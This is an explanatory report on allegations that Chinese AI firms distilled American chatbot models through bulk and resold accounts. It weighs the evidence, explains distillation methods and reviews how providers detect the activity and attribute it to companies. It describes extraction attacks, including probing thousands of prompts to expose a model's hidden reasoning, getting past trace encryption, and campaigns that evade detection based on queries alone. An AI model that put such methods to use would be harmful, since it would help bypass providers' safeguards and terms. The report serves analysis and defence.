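# Are commercial chatbot accounts used to train or test hostile states' AI systems? The claims and the evidence

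## What is being claimed, and what would count as evidence?

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions, write code and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. The best-known American ones are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models, which power ChatGPT. All three companies sell access over the internet, so another developer can save the replies and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Since early 2025, American companies and officials have accused Chinese AI developers of doing this in bulk, covertly and against the providers' rules. China's government rejects the accusation.

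The most formal version of the charge is a joint advisory that the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation published on 8 September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". In February, Anthropic had already warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that foreign labs that distil American models can "feed these unprotected capabilities into military, intelligence, and surveillance systems".

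Neither statement amounts to a claim that the Chinese army trains its AI on Claude, though a hurried reader could combine them into one. "Can" describes a possibility, and awareness is weaker than direction, as The Next Web pointed out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Headline writers have been less careful. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, complained in a memo of foreign entities "principally based in China", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. The Washington Examiner covered the same memo under the headline *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, which attributes to the country what the memo attributed to entities based mainly there.

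### Six steps from an account to an army

Six separate claims lie between a chatbot account and a state's AI system, and each needs its own support:

1. Accounts under one organisation's control sent the queries.
2. The organisation kept the answers as data.
3. It used the data to train or test a particular, named model.
4. The model got better as a result.
5. The model's developer acts for a state, or with one.
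6. A state body, such as an army or a police force, uses the model.

As an invented example, a company called Lantern, in a country that Anthropic does not serve, runs 300 accounts through a reseller and sends Claude half a million programming questions. Anthropic's investigators match the accounts' payment cards and internet addresses to Lantern's staff. This is solid evidence for step 1, but it doesn't show that Lantern trained a model on the answers. Lantern may employ 200 programmers who paste Claude's code straight into the company's shopping app. If it did save the answers for training, its researchers may have tried a tenth of them, seen no improvement and dropped the experiment. Or the training may have worked, and Lantern may have put the improved model online for anyone to download. If a naval laboratory downloads a Lantern model a year later, it could still be a version from before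 Lantern began collecting Claude's answers, and Lantern may never learn that the laboratory exists.

Even if each of these gaps is small, together they make the whole chain doubtful. If steps 2 to 6 each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the steps before them were true, the whole chain would have only about a one in three chance of being true (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The percentages are invented, as Lantern is, but the innocent explanation at step 2 has a real example. NSA, CISA and FBI reported that MiniMax, besides harvesting answers, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its own internal software work.

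Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, an article in an American journal of law and security policy, cites dozens of contracts, documented by the research institute the Jamestown Foundation, in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) sought to procure systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts bear directly on step 6, but they do not show whether answers from Claude or ChatGPT shaped the DeepSeek version in question. They also do not establish that DeepSeek took part, since others can download its models and build on them.

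Step 4 is also hard to settle because, according to the same article, outsiders can hardly measure how much a model gained from any one campaign. The people who might know disagree. One US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several (Reuters, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). Moonshot has told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

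### Accounts, exchanges and models

People who use Claude or ChatGPT at home usually take out a subscription, which gives them access through an app or web page for a flat monthly fee, with a cap on usage. Software developers more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own programs send requests directly to the model, thousands an hour if needed. The provider charges for API use by the token. Large firms may instead use the same models through a cloud company. The cloud company then holds the customer's account, and the model's developer may know less about who is using the model.

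For bulk collection, a flat-fee subscription can be cheaper than metered API access. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers to save money. Help Net Security explained in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) that operators spread their requests over pools of such accounts to stay under the usage limits, and switch between subscriptions, APIs and cloud services depending on availability. Many also buy access from proxy resellers, which sell use of a provider's models through accounts the resellers control. People in China call these resellers "transfer stations".

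Providers count harvesting in exchanges, each made up of one request and the model's reply. This is a rough measure because a reply can be one line or many pages of code, and the published totals can include replies that nobody used for training.

In distillation, one model (the student) learns from the answers of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Companies have coined stronger terms for the disputed kind. Anthropic, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without authorisation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train,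 reproduce or improve another.

Both definitions depend on what happens to the answers afterwards. A provider normally sees only the requests that reach its own servers, while the training takes place on someone else's machines. OpenAI therefore described the activity it disrupted as "consistent with" adversarial distillation. A provider can sometimes see more, because the customer uses the model to build the training system itself. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs.

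Accounts can also be used for testing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A company that wants to know how its model compares with Claude may run Claude on the same tasks, sending thousands of repetitive requests without training on any of the answers. The distinction between testing and training is less clear when a developer uses one model to grade another's work, because the developer can use the grades to guide further training as well as to measure its results.

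People can use an open-weight model without an account with its developer. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer has no log of what these users ask. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot used includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but that entry is not by itself evidence that anyone misused an OpenAI account.

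### Who may use the American models, and for what

Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. It also lists Russia and Iran as unsupported countries. The NSA, CISA and FBI refer to geographic restrictions at American AI companies generally.

These limits make almost any use of Claude from Shanghai a breach, whatever its purpose. An engineer who buys access to Claude from a reseller to fix a broken web page breaks the same rule as a company collecting a million answers. Knowing that a user works for a state institution does not establish the purpose either. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

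OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. These restrictions apply to customers in America too. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

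Breaking a provider's terms is not automatically a crime. Reuters describes distillation as legal and common around the world. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the collecting could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft.

### Three grades of evidence

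The best evidence is material that an outsider can check: a research paper, a patent, a procurement notice, or a model that anyone can download and test. Reuters reporters went through more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents, including a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The researchers themselves report steps 1 to 3. However, the quantities are far smaller than in the alleged campaigns, and a university paper cannot show that a company ran thousands of fake accounts.

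Public documents can also be evidence against a claim. In the papers that Reuters reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but does not instruct companies to distil American models. This makes it less likely that Beijing ordered the harvesting, which is one reading of step 5, but it does not rule out unpublished orders.

Findings get a middle grade if they come from a party that holds the logs and publishes details. In February 2026 Anthropic published a count of exchanges for each company it accused. It said it based its attribution on internet addresses, data attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It also said that the request data in one campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because Anthropic keeps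 the logs. Anthropic's stake in the outcome is another reason to examine the finding closely, though not to dismiss it. The company supports limits on chip exports to China and wrote that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

Specific details are useful even to readers who can't see the logs, because they can check whether those details are wrong. NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek did its harvesting for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it harvested, and those came out in August and September 2025, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

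The lowest grade of evidence is bare assertion. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. Listeners had to trust him that this evidence existed. Defense One (2026) observed that the White House memo of April 2026 cited no specific companies. The agencies' phrase about Chinese government awareness is also a bare assertion, since they give no reason for it where they use it. Officials may have good secret grounds for such statements, but the public can't check them.

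One announcement can contain claims of different grades. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 4,000 users had sent 16,000 requests with a telltale extraction pattern over two days in July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. This count gets the middle grade. OpenAI also tied a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. That claim gets the lowest grade because OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

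### The main disclosures, January 2025 to November 2026

- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, and Sacks alleges that the company distilled OpenAI's models.
- **Early 2025:** OpenAI says that it and Microsoft have been banning accounts they suspect of distillation, as Engadget recalls.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI writes to a House committee about DeepSeek, and Google reports attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities, according to Just Security.
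- **23 February 2026:** Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
- **22 April 2026:** The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances a bill to list and sanction those responsible for extraction, as Just Security reports in *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.
- **23 April 2026:** The White House releases the Kratsios memo.
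- **Spring 2026:** A State Department cable names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asks American diplomats to raise the matter abroad, according to TechRadar.
- **23 July 2026:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that sanctions "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft.
- **8 September 2026:** NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies.
- **September 2026:** Anthropic reports further campaigns by seven labs based in China.
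- **30 September 2026:** OpenAI discloses the July campaign and links part of it to people associated with Moonshot.
- **17 November 2026:** Reuters publishes its review of Chinese documents.

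## How are one model's answers used to train another?

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name and classic form. A company that distills a rival's model through chatbot accounts normally has to use a cruder version, because the classic method needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and the accounts return only text.

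### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. If the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model might give 90% to "Canberra", 7% to "Sydney", 2% to "Melbourne" and 1% to everything else.

In classic distillation, the student trains on all of these probabilities. The training program measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights to narrow the gap. For a prompt x and a text of n tokens, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is:

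$$L_{\text{probabilities}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v} q(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here q is the teacher's probability, p is the student's, v runs through the vocabulary, and y with the subscript "<t" is the text before position t. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the student gives "Canberra" 50%, "Sydney" 40%, "Melbourne" 5% and the rest 5%, the divergence at this position is about 0.37.

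The small probabilities carry a lot of information. A picture of a BMW is unlikely to be a garbage truck, to use an example from Hinton and colleagues, but it is far less likely to be a carrot, and a student can learn from the difference. To make such small numbers count, they divided the teacher's raw score z for each option by a "temperature" T above 1 before turning the scores into probabilities, which flattens the distribution:

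$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports a test on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. When every 3 was removed from the smaller network's training examples, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after one setting was corrected.

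Someone with a chatbot account sees only the word "Canberra". The student can still learn from it by supervised fine-tuning, which means further training to reproduce example answers. The loss is then:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This loss is low when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote. In the example it is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and it falls towards zero as the student's probability for "Canberra" approaches 100%. The loss no longer includes the teacher's 7% for "Sydney". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first formula turns into the second when only the teacher's chosen token is known.

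A collector can recover some of the lost information by repeating a question. If it asks the same question 100 times, the teacher will answer "Sydney" about seven times, and a student trained on all 100 replies will learn roughly the right proportions. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) traces this approach to Kim and Rush (2016), who aimed to match the teacher's distribution over whole answers.

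Matching the probabilities directly requires the teacher's full distribution at every position, and both models must split text into tokens the same way so that their positions line up. The strongest teachers usually meet neither requirement, according to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), and *SODA* (2026) names GPT-5 and Claude as models that outsiders can reach only through generated text. Even a partial list of probabilities would be useful to a collector. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tested students on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. Those trained on the probabilities of only about 15 tokens at each position scored within half a percentage point of those trained on the probabilities of the whole vocabulary.

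### From prompts to a fine-tuned student

The developer first chooses prompts that cover the skills it wants. It can take them from public problem sets or its own users' conversations, or it can give a model a few human-written tasks and have it generate more. Selecting prompts strategically may not help much. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) used 5,000 prompts in ten categories, including coding, summarising and conflicting instructions. Picking prompts on which the model being trained disagreed with the model supplying the answers did not consistently beat a random selection balanced across the categories.

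A program then sends the prompts and saves the replies, often several for each prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that small student models sometimes learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long and elaborate reasoning.

The developer then cleans the data, because a student model trained on uncleaned data also picks up the teacher's errors and mannerisms. Software removes near-duplicates, garbled text and replies in the wrong format, and a model may score the rest so that the developer can keep the best. For mathematics and programming, software can also check the answers by comparing them with known answers or running the code.

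The invented company Lantern, for example, collects four replies to each of 2,000 programming problems, which makes 8,000 exchanges. The average prompt has 300 tokens and the average reply 1,200, so the collection totals 12 million tokens, 9.6 million of them in the replies.

| Stage | Exchanges left | Tokens in the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 8,000 | 9.6 million |
| After removing cut-off and malformed replies | 7,600 | 9.1 million |
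| After running the code and keeping what works | 4,560 | 5.5 million |
| After removing near-duplicates | 3,500 | 4.2 million |

Lantern fine-tunes its student on the 3,500 remaining examples. It goes through them three times in batches of 128 and adjusts the student's weights after each batch, about 82 times in all. The provider logged 8,000 exchanges, more than twice the number of examples the student trained on.

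The proportions are realistic. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected 16 answers to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, and an automatic checker accepted 22,222 of the 48,000 answers (46%). The alleged campaigns are far larger. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in February 2026 were as long as Lantern's, they would contain 24 billion tokens.

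### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and it gives a student model an example of how to split a problem up, carry out the steps and check the result. If the student is trained only on the final answer, such as "42", it has just one or two tokens to learn from.

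Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, trained small student models on either full reasoning traces or final answers alone. A student with 1.5 billion weights (Qwen2.5-1.5B) solved 74.9% of a set of school-level word problems when trained on traces, against 6.1% when trained on answers alone. On harder competition problems, it solved 44.2% with traces and 10.4% without. The gap was much smaller for the weakest student, which solved 8.2% of the competition problems with traces and 6.5% without. The comparison leaves out the students' scores before training, so some of the gap may exist because answer-only training made them worse, since it teaches a model to skip its working.

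Students seem to learn a way of working from the traces more than they learn facts. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned some students on the 22,222 traces that ended in a correct answer and others on the 25,778 that ended in a wrong one. The students trained on wrong answers improved 94.7% as much on mathematics tests as those trained on correct ones. The variety of problems also mattered little, since 500 problems with 128 sampled answers each worked about as well as 16,000 problems with four each. These were fairly small open-weight models, and the result may not carry over to the largest ones. If it does, checking every answer for correctness is less important than developers have assumed, and traces from one subject can improve a student in others. Anthropic reports that its own research found improvement across subjects, including in biology and hacking, but gives no figures.

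Providers began hiding the raw traces early on. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, it showed users only a summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the traces.

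Anthropic now has a similar policy. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, customers see either a summary written by a separate model or no reasoning at all. The full trace leaves the company's servers only in encrypted form. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* says the encryption is there to prevent distillation. Some campaigns got round the protection and recovered reasoning, and Anthropic tightened it during 2026.

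Even when its reasoning traces are hidden, a model can give worked explanations, including explanations of answers that somebody else supplies. For *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini 2,674 questions with their correct answers and obtained usable summaries of the reasoning for 2,408 of them. Such explanations are written after the fact and may leave out the false starts and checks of a real trace.

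### Scores as rewards, and models that write the exercises

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text has a weakness. During training the student always continues the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own. One early mistake can take it into a situation that no training example covered, and in a long task such mistakes add up. Developers therefore often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the student practises on its own answers and a score, called the reward, tells the training program which ones to encourage. The aim is to make the average reward as high as possible:

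$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and the average covers answers the student itself writes. In one common version, the student writes several answers to the same prompt. If four answers score 3, 8, 4 and 5, the average is 5. Training then makes the answer that scored 8 more likely and those that scored 3 and 4 less likely, and leaves the one that scored 5 roughly as it was.

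A teacher model can supply these scores. A developer with full access to the teacher can use its probabilities to reward or penalise each token. A developer with only an account can send the teacher the student's answer and a marking scheme, and ask for a grade. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek had sent Claude such grading tasks. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another option that needs only the teacher's text. The developer trains an additional model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and gives the student a higher reward the more its answers resemble the teacher's.

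When the teacher only gives grades, none of its sentences enter the student's training data. The student may improve a great deal without picking up the teacher's phrasing, so a search for copied wording could miss the teacher's role.

A teacher model can also write the training tasks. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an assistant that can look up weather forecasts. One model invents a request, the tools available and the correct answer. The request might be to find out whether it will rain in Leiden this weekend and whether an umbrella is needed. A second model carries out the task, including the call to the forecasting tool. A third checks that the call was valid and that the answer fits the forecast, and the developer keeps only the attempts that pass.

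For programming, the exercise may be a faulty program with a set of tests, and the reward is 1 if the student's repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Developers call the whole package, including the software in which the student works, an environment. Once a teacher has written one, the student can practise in it thousands of times without another request to the teacher, so tasks are valuable as well as answers. According to Anthropic, the campaigns it detected were meant to collect either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning.

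A developer can do much of this without a rival's model. It can have its own model generate solutions to mathematics problems, keep the ones that reach the right answer and train the model on those. A sudden improvement in a company's model is therefore weak evidence of distillation.

### Four things people confuse with distillation

A student model trained on a teacher model's answers never receives the teacher's weights and can at best approximate it, whereas a thief who breaks into a provider's servers and copies the weights can run the original model. After Hasan trained a Qwen student on its teacher's answers, another model could still pick out the teacher's answer 8 percentage points more often than chance, down from 16 points before the training.

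Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a company's own data, such as medical records or customer letters, also requires no access to a rival's accounts. Fine-tuning and distillation are often combined, because an open-weight model is a convenient student for someone who has collected answers from another model. An open-weight model can also be the teacher. Anyone who runs it on their own computers can read its probabilities and train a student on them, which is the classic method.

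A model can also learn from ChatGPT's answers through the web. People post the answers on forums, blogs and code-sharing sites, and developers gather web pages in bulk to train new models. The effect on a model may resemble that of a small distillation campaign, even if its developer never opened a ChatGPT account, sent any requests or intended to collect the answers.

Finally, an engineer may use a chatbot to write a training program. Claude might write the code that loads the data, starts the training and draws the charts, while the data comes from somewhere else. The student model then learns nothing from Claude's answers, though the engineer may still be breaking Anthropic's rules. According to Anthropic, SenseTime both had Claude write its distillation program and fed that program transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, which it had bought from data vendors.

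## How do providers detect harvesting and decide who is behind it?

SenseTime's data vendors are part of a large trade in access to American models, and most customers in that trade have nothing to do with training AI. A provider that finds a suspicious account may be looking at a company's training team, a reseller with hundreds of unrelated customers, or both. It has to detect the harvesting first and then judge which organisation is behind the accounts.

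### The market for resold access

Qian (2026) reports in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that proxy resellers in China advertise openly on GitHub, Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. Professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists buy access to Claude from them, usually at 70 to 90% below the official price. In *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese contributor to the forum LessWrong describes dozens of such services on Taobao and dates their rise to mid-2024.

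Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes how Chinese companies also used subsidiaries registered abroad. To stop this, Anthropic barred any business more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions in September 2025.

Qian explains that some resellers keep their prices low by collecting free trial credits and student discounts, buying other people's unused allowances, or splitting one $200-a-month subscription among many users. Others pay with stolen cards, though she could not establish how common this is. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, adds that some resellers get free answers through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots. Anthropic reports that resellers also often use stolen API keys. These are secret codes that identify a paying customer's software, so stealing them harms that customer.

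Resellers can also make money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model than the one they advertise, and by selling records of their customers' conversations.

The best independent evidence on whether resellers swap models comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, found the addresses of 17 resellers in the code of 187 research papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity. The team then tested eight models in depth at each of three resellers. It sent questions designed to bring out differences between models and compared the replies with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the replies matched a different model from the one on sale. At two resellers, the replies sold as GPT-5 matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese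 model.

The matching method is fairly reliable. In tests on known models, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of swaps. Two resellers seemed to answer requests for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a mismatch does not always mean that the customer got a worse model. Bad answers do not prove a swap either. The model that the three resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's own service, but the method still identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

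A larger survey found far less swapping. BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) found signs of a swap at 10 of 171 reseller services (6%). BazaarLink has a commercial interest in this market, and its tests may have missed some swaps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that tests based on text alone need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions. The rate for Claude is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues tested only GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models.

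The trade in saved conversations is harder to document. Every request and reply passes through the reseller's server, where the reseller can keep a copy. Programming sessions are especially useful as training data because they contain real problems, long chains of attempts and solutions that a person has checked. In May 2026 Qian reported that Chinese developers said resellers made their real profit from selling such records, but that nobody had verified systematic selling. She also found collections of Claude's reasoning, with no clear origin, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In September, Anthropic named SenseTime as a buyer and accused MiniMax of running its own reseller through a shell company.

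If a company buys saved conversations, the provider may have no record that connects the company to them. Its logs show a programmer in Shenzhen fixing a web page, and the sale happens elsewhere, perhaps months later. A reseller that swaps models will also sell mislabelled transcripts, so the buyer may believe it is training on Claude's answers when some of them came from a cheaper Chinese model.

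### Signals in the traffic

Harvesting is easier to recognise from many requests than from one. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, someone is probably building a data set.

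The most basic signals are volume and repetition. A harvesting program sends many requests built from one template, whereas a person's requests vary in subject. Harvesters also tend to concentrate on a few skills that are valuable for training, such as programming or using software tools. Honest businesses can show the same volume and repetition. An insurance company that has Claude summarise 50,000 claims also reuses one template, although that template is of little use for training a general model.

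Other signals show that accounts are under common control. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns with coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, meaning a program was dividing the work among the accounts. These signals don't show what the accounts are used for, since colleagues at one company often share a payment card too.

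Unusually heavy use of a subscription can also be a sign of harvesting. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to compare usage with the type of subscription, and to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and individual accounts with as much traffic as a large firm. A program can use an account more heavily than a person because it doesn't have to stop to read the replies or sleep. But a reseller that splits one subscription among 20 programmers produces the same excess, so this signal detects sharing at least as well as harvesting.

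Providers also use classifiers, which are models trained to sort requests into categories. Anthropic built some to recognise attempts to obtain reasoning traces, such as a request that Claude imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has already given and write it out step by step. Harvesters adapt to these classifiers. Anthropic reported that one company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would expose Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Classifiers can also flag legitimate requests, such as a student asking for every step of a proof in order to understand it.

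Older detection methods look at one account at a time. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) instead compares a whole stretch of traffic, which may mix many users' requests, with past honest traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how much a provider could learn this way from the text of requests alone, without payment or network data.

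Khilar used real ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. The detector turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its subject. It then measures how each account's requests differ from ordinary traffic in previous weeks and looks for a group of accounts that differ in the same way. It raises an alarm if the group stands out more than the most unusual groups of ordinary users did in the past.

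Khilar tested detection by adding 50 simulated harvesting accounts, each no busier than a typical user. Methods that examined accounts one at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. In a final test on 17 weeks of data not used to design them, detectors that examined groups of accounts flagged a campaign of mathematics questions in 86 to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

The results were much worse in more realistic conditions. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts the detector monitored, but a real provider has millions of honest customers. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Campaigns with questions on a broad range of subjects almost completely escaped detection even at the higher share.

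Khilar also simulated an honest customer who ran a standard mathematics benchmark from three or ten accounts. In the weeks used for development, this set off the detector about 80% of the time, as often as harvesting did. The detector flags groups of accounts that have all turned to one unusual subject, and people do that for many reasons, including homework deadlines. A provider that relies on requests alone therefore cannot tell a company testing Claude from one copying it.

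### Why most flagged accounts are honest

When harvesting is rare, most of the accounts that even a very accurate classifier flags belong to honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is used for harvesting. Its classifier catches 95% of the harvesting accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the honest ones. These figures are invented and deliberately favor high accuracy.

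| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

Of roughly 1,095 flagged accounts, only 95 harvest, which is about 9%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(\text{harvesting}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.0001\times 0.95}{0.0001\times 0.95+0.9999\times 0.001}\approx 0.087$$

The flag raises the probability that an account is harvesting from 0.01% to nearly 9%, which is a good reason to look more closely. But automatically banning every flagged account would remove more than ten honest customers for each harvester.

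Links between accounts help a great deal. Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the million accounts fall into 50,000 groups of 20, and that the accounts in each group share a payment card. The 100 harvesting accounts make up five of these groups. The provider now investigates only groups in which the classifier flags at least three accounts. All five harvesting groups will almost certainly qualify. If false alarms strike honest accounts independently, an honest group has only about a one in 900,000 chance of collecting three of them:

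$$\binom{20}{3}\times 0.001^3\approx 0.0000011$$

Among 50,000 groups, the provider should expect about 0.06 false alarms alongside the five real cases. With the same classifier, the chance that a flagged group is harvesting has risen from 9% to about 99%.

However, false alarms are not independent. If one account at a company looks suspicious because the company is running a benchmark, the other 19 probably will too. With five such companies among the 50,000 groups, the provider would flag five harvesters and five honest customers, so only about 50% of the flagged groups would be harvesters, down from 99%. Linking accounts removes errors caused by chance, but it can't distinguish harvesting from an honest activity that resembles it. To do that, an investigator needs evidence of what the group is doing, such as a script that converts the replies into training data.

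Links also help find the rest of a campaign. When Khilar gave the detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96 to 100% of the accounts in the campaign. The detector had some unrealistic help, since it was given the campaign's size and used thresholds set with hindsight. Still, the result suggests that the text of requests is more useful for extending a case that began with a shared card or address than for starting one.

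### From a group of accounts to a company

Investigators next need evidence that links the accounts to an organisation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, which describes its investigators' work, says the company draws such links only "where the evidence allows".

A network address identifies the machine that connected to the provider, so it is strong evidence if that machine is in the accused company's office. But a reseller's customers connect to the reseller, and the provider sees only the reseller's address. Addresses are therefore more useful for finding a pool of accounts than for identifying who pays to use it.

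Request metadata, the technical information sent with a request, can be more revealing. It may include the name of the program that sent the request or an identifier for the user. Anthropic said that metadata matched senior Moonshot staff and led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek. A link to a specific employee is hard to explain as coincidence, although an employee can use Claude without the employer's knowledge. Anthropic did not publish which metadata it used, so outsiders cannot judge how easily someone could have faked it or how many other people it would fit.

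Timing can support an attribution. Anthropic compared the timing of the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. It also observed that nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The switch shows that someone was managing the accounts centrally and wanted the newest model, but it is little evidence of who that was, because a reseller whose customers want the newest model would do the same. The match with MiniMax's plans is more specific evidence, but AI companies release models so often that some dates will match by chance.

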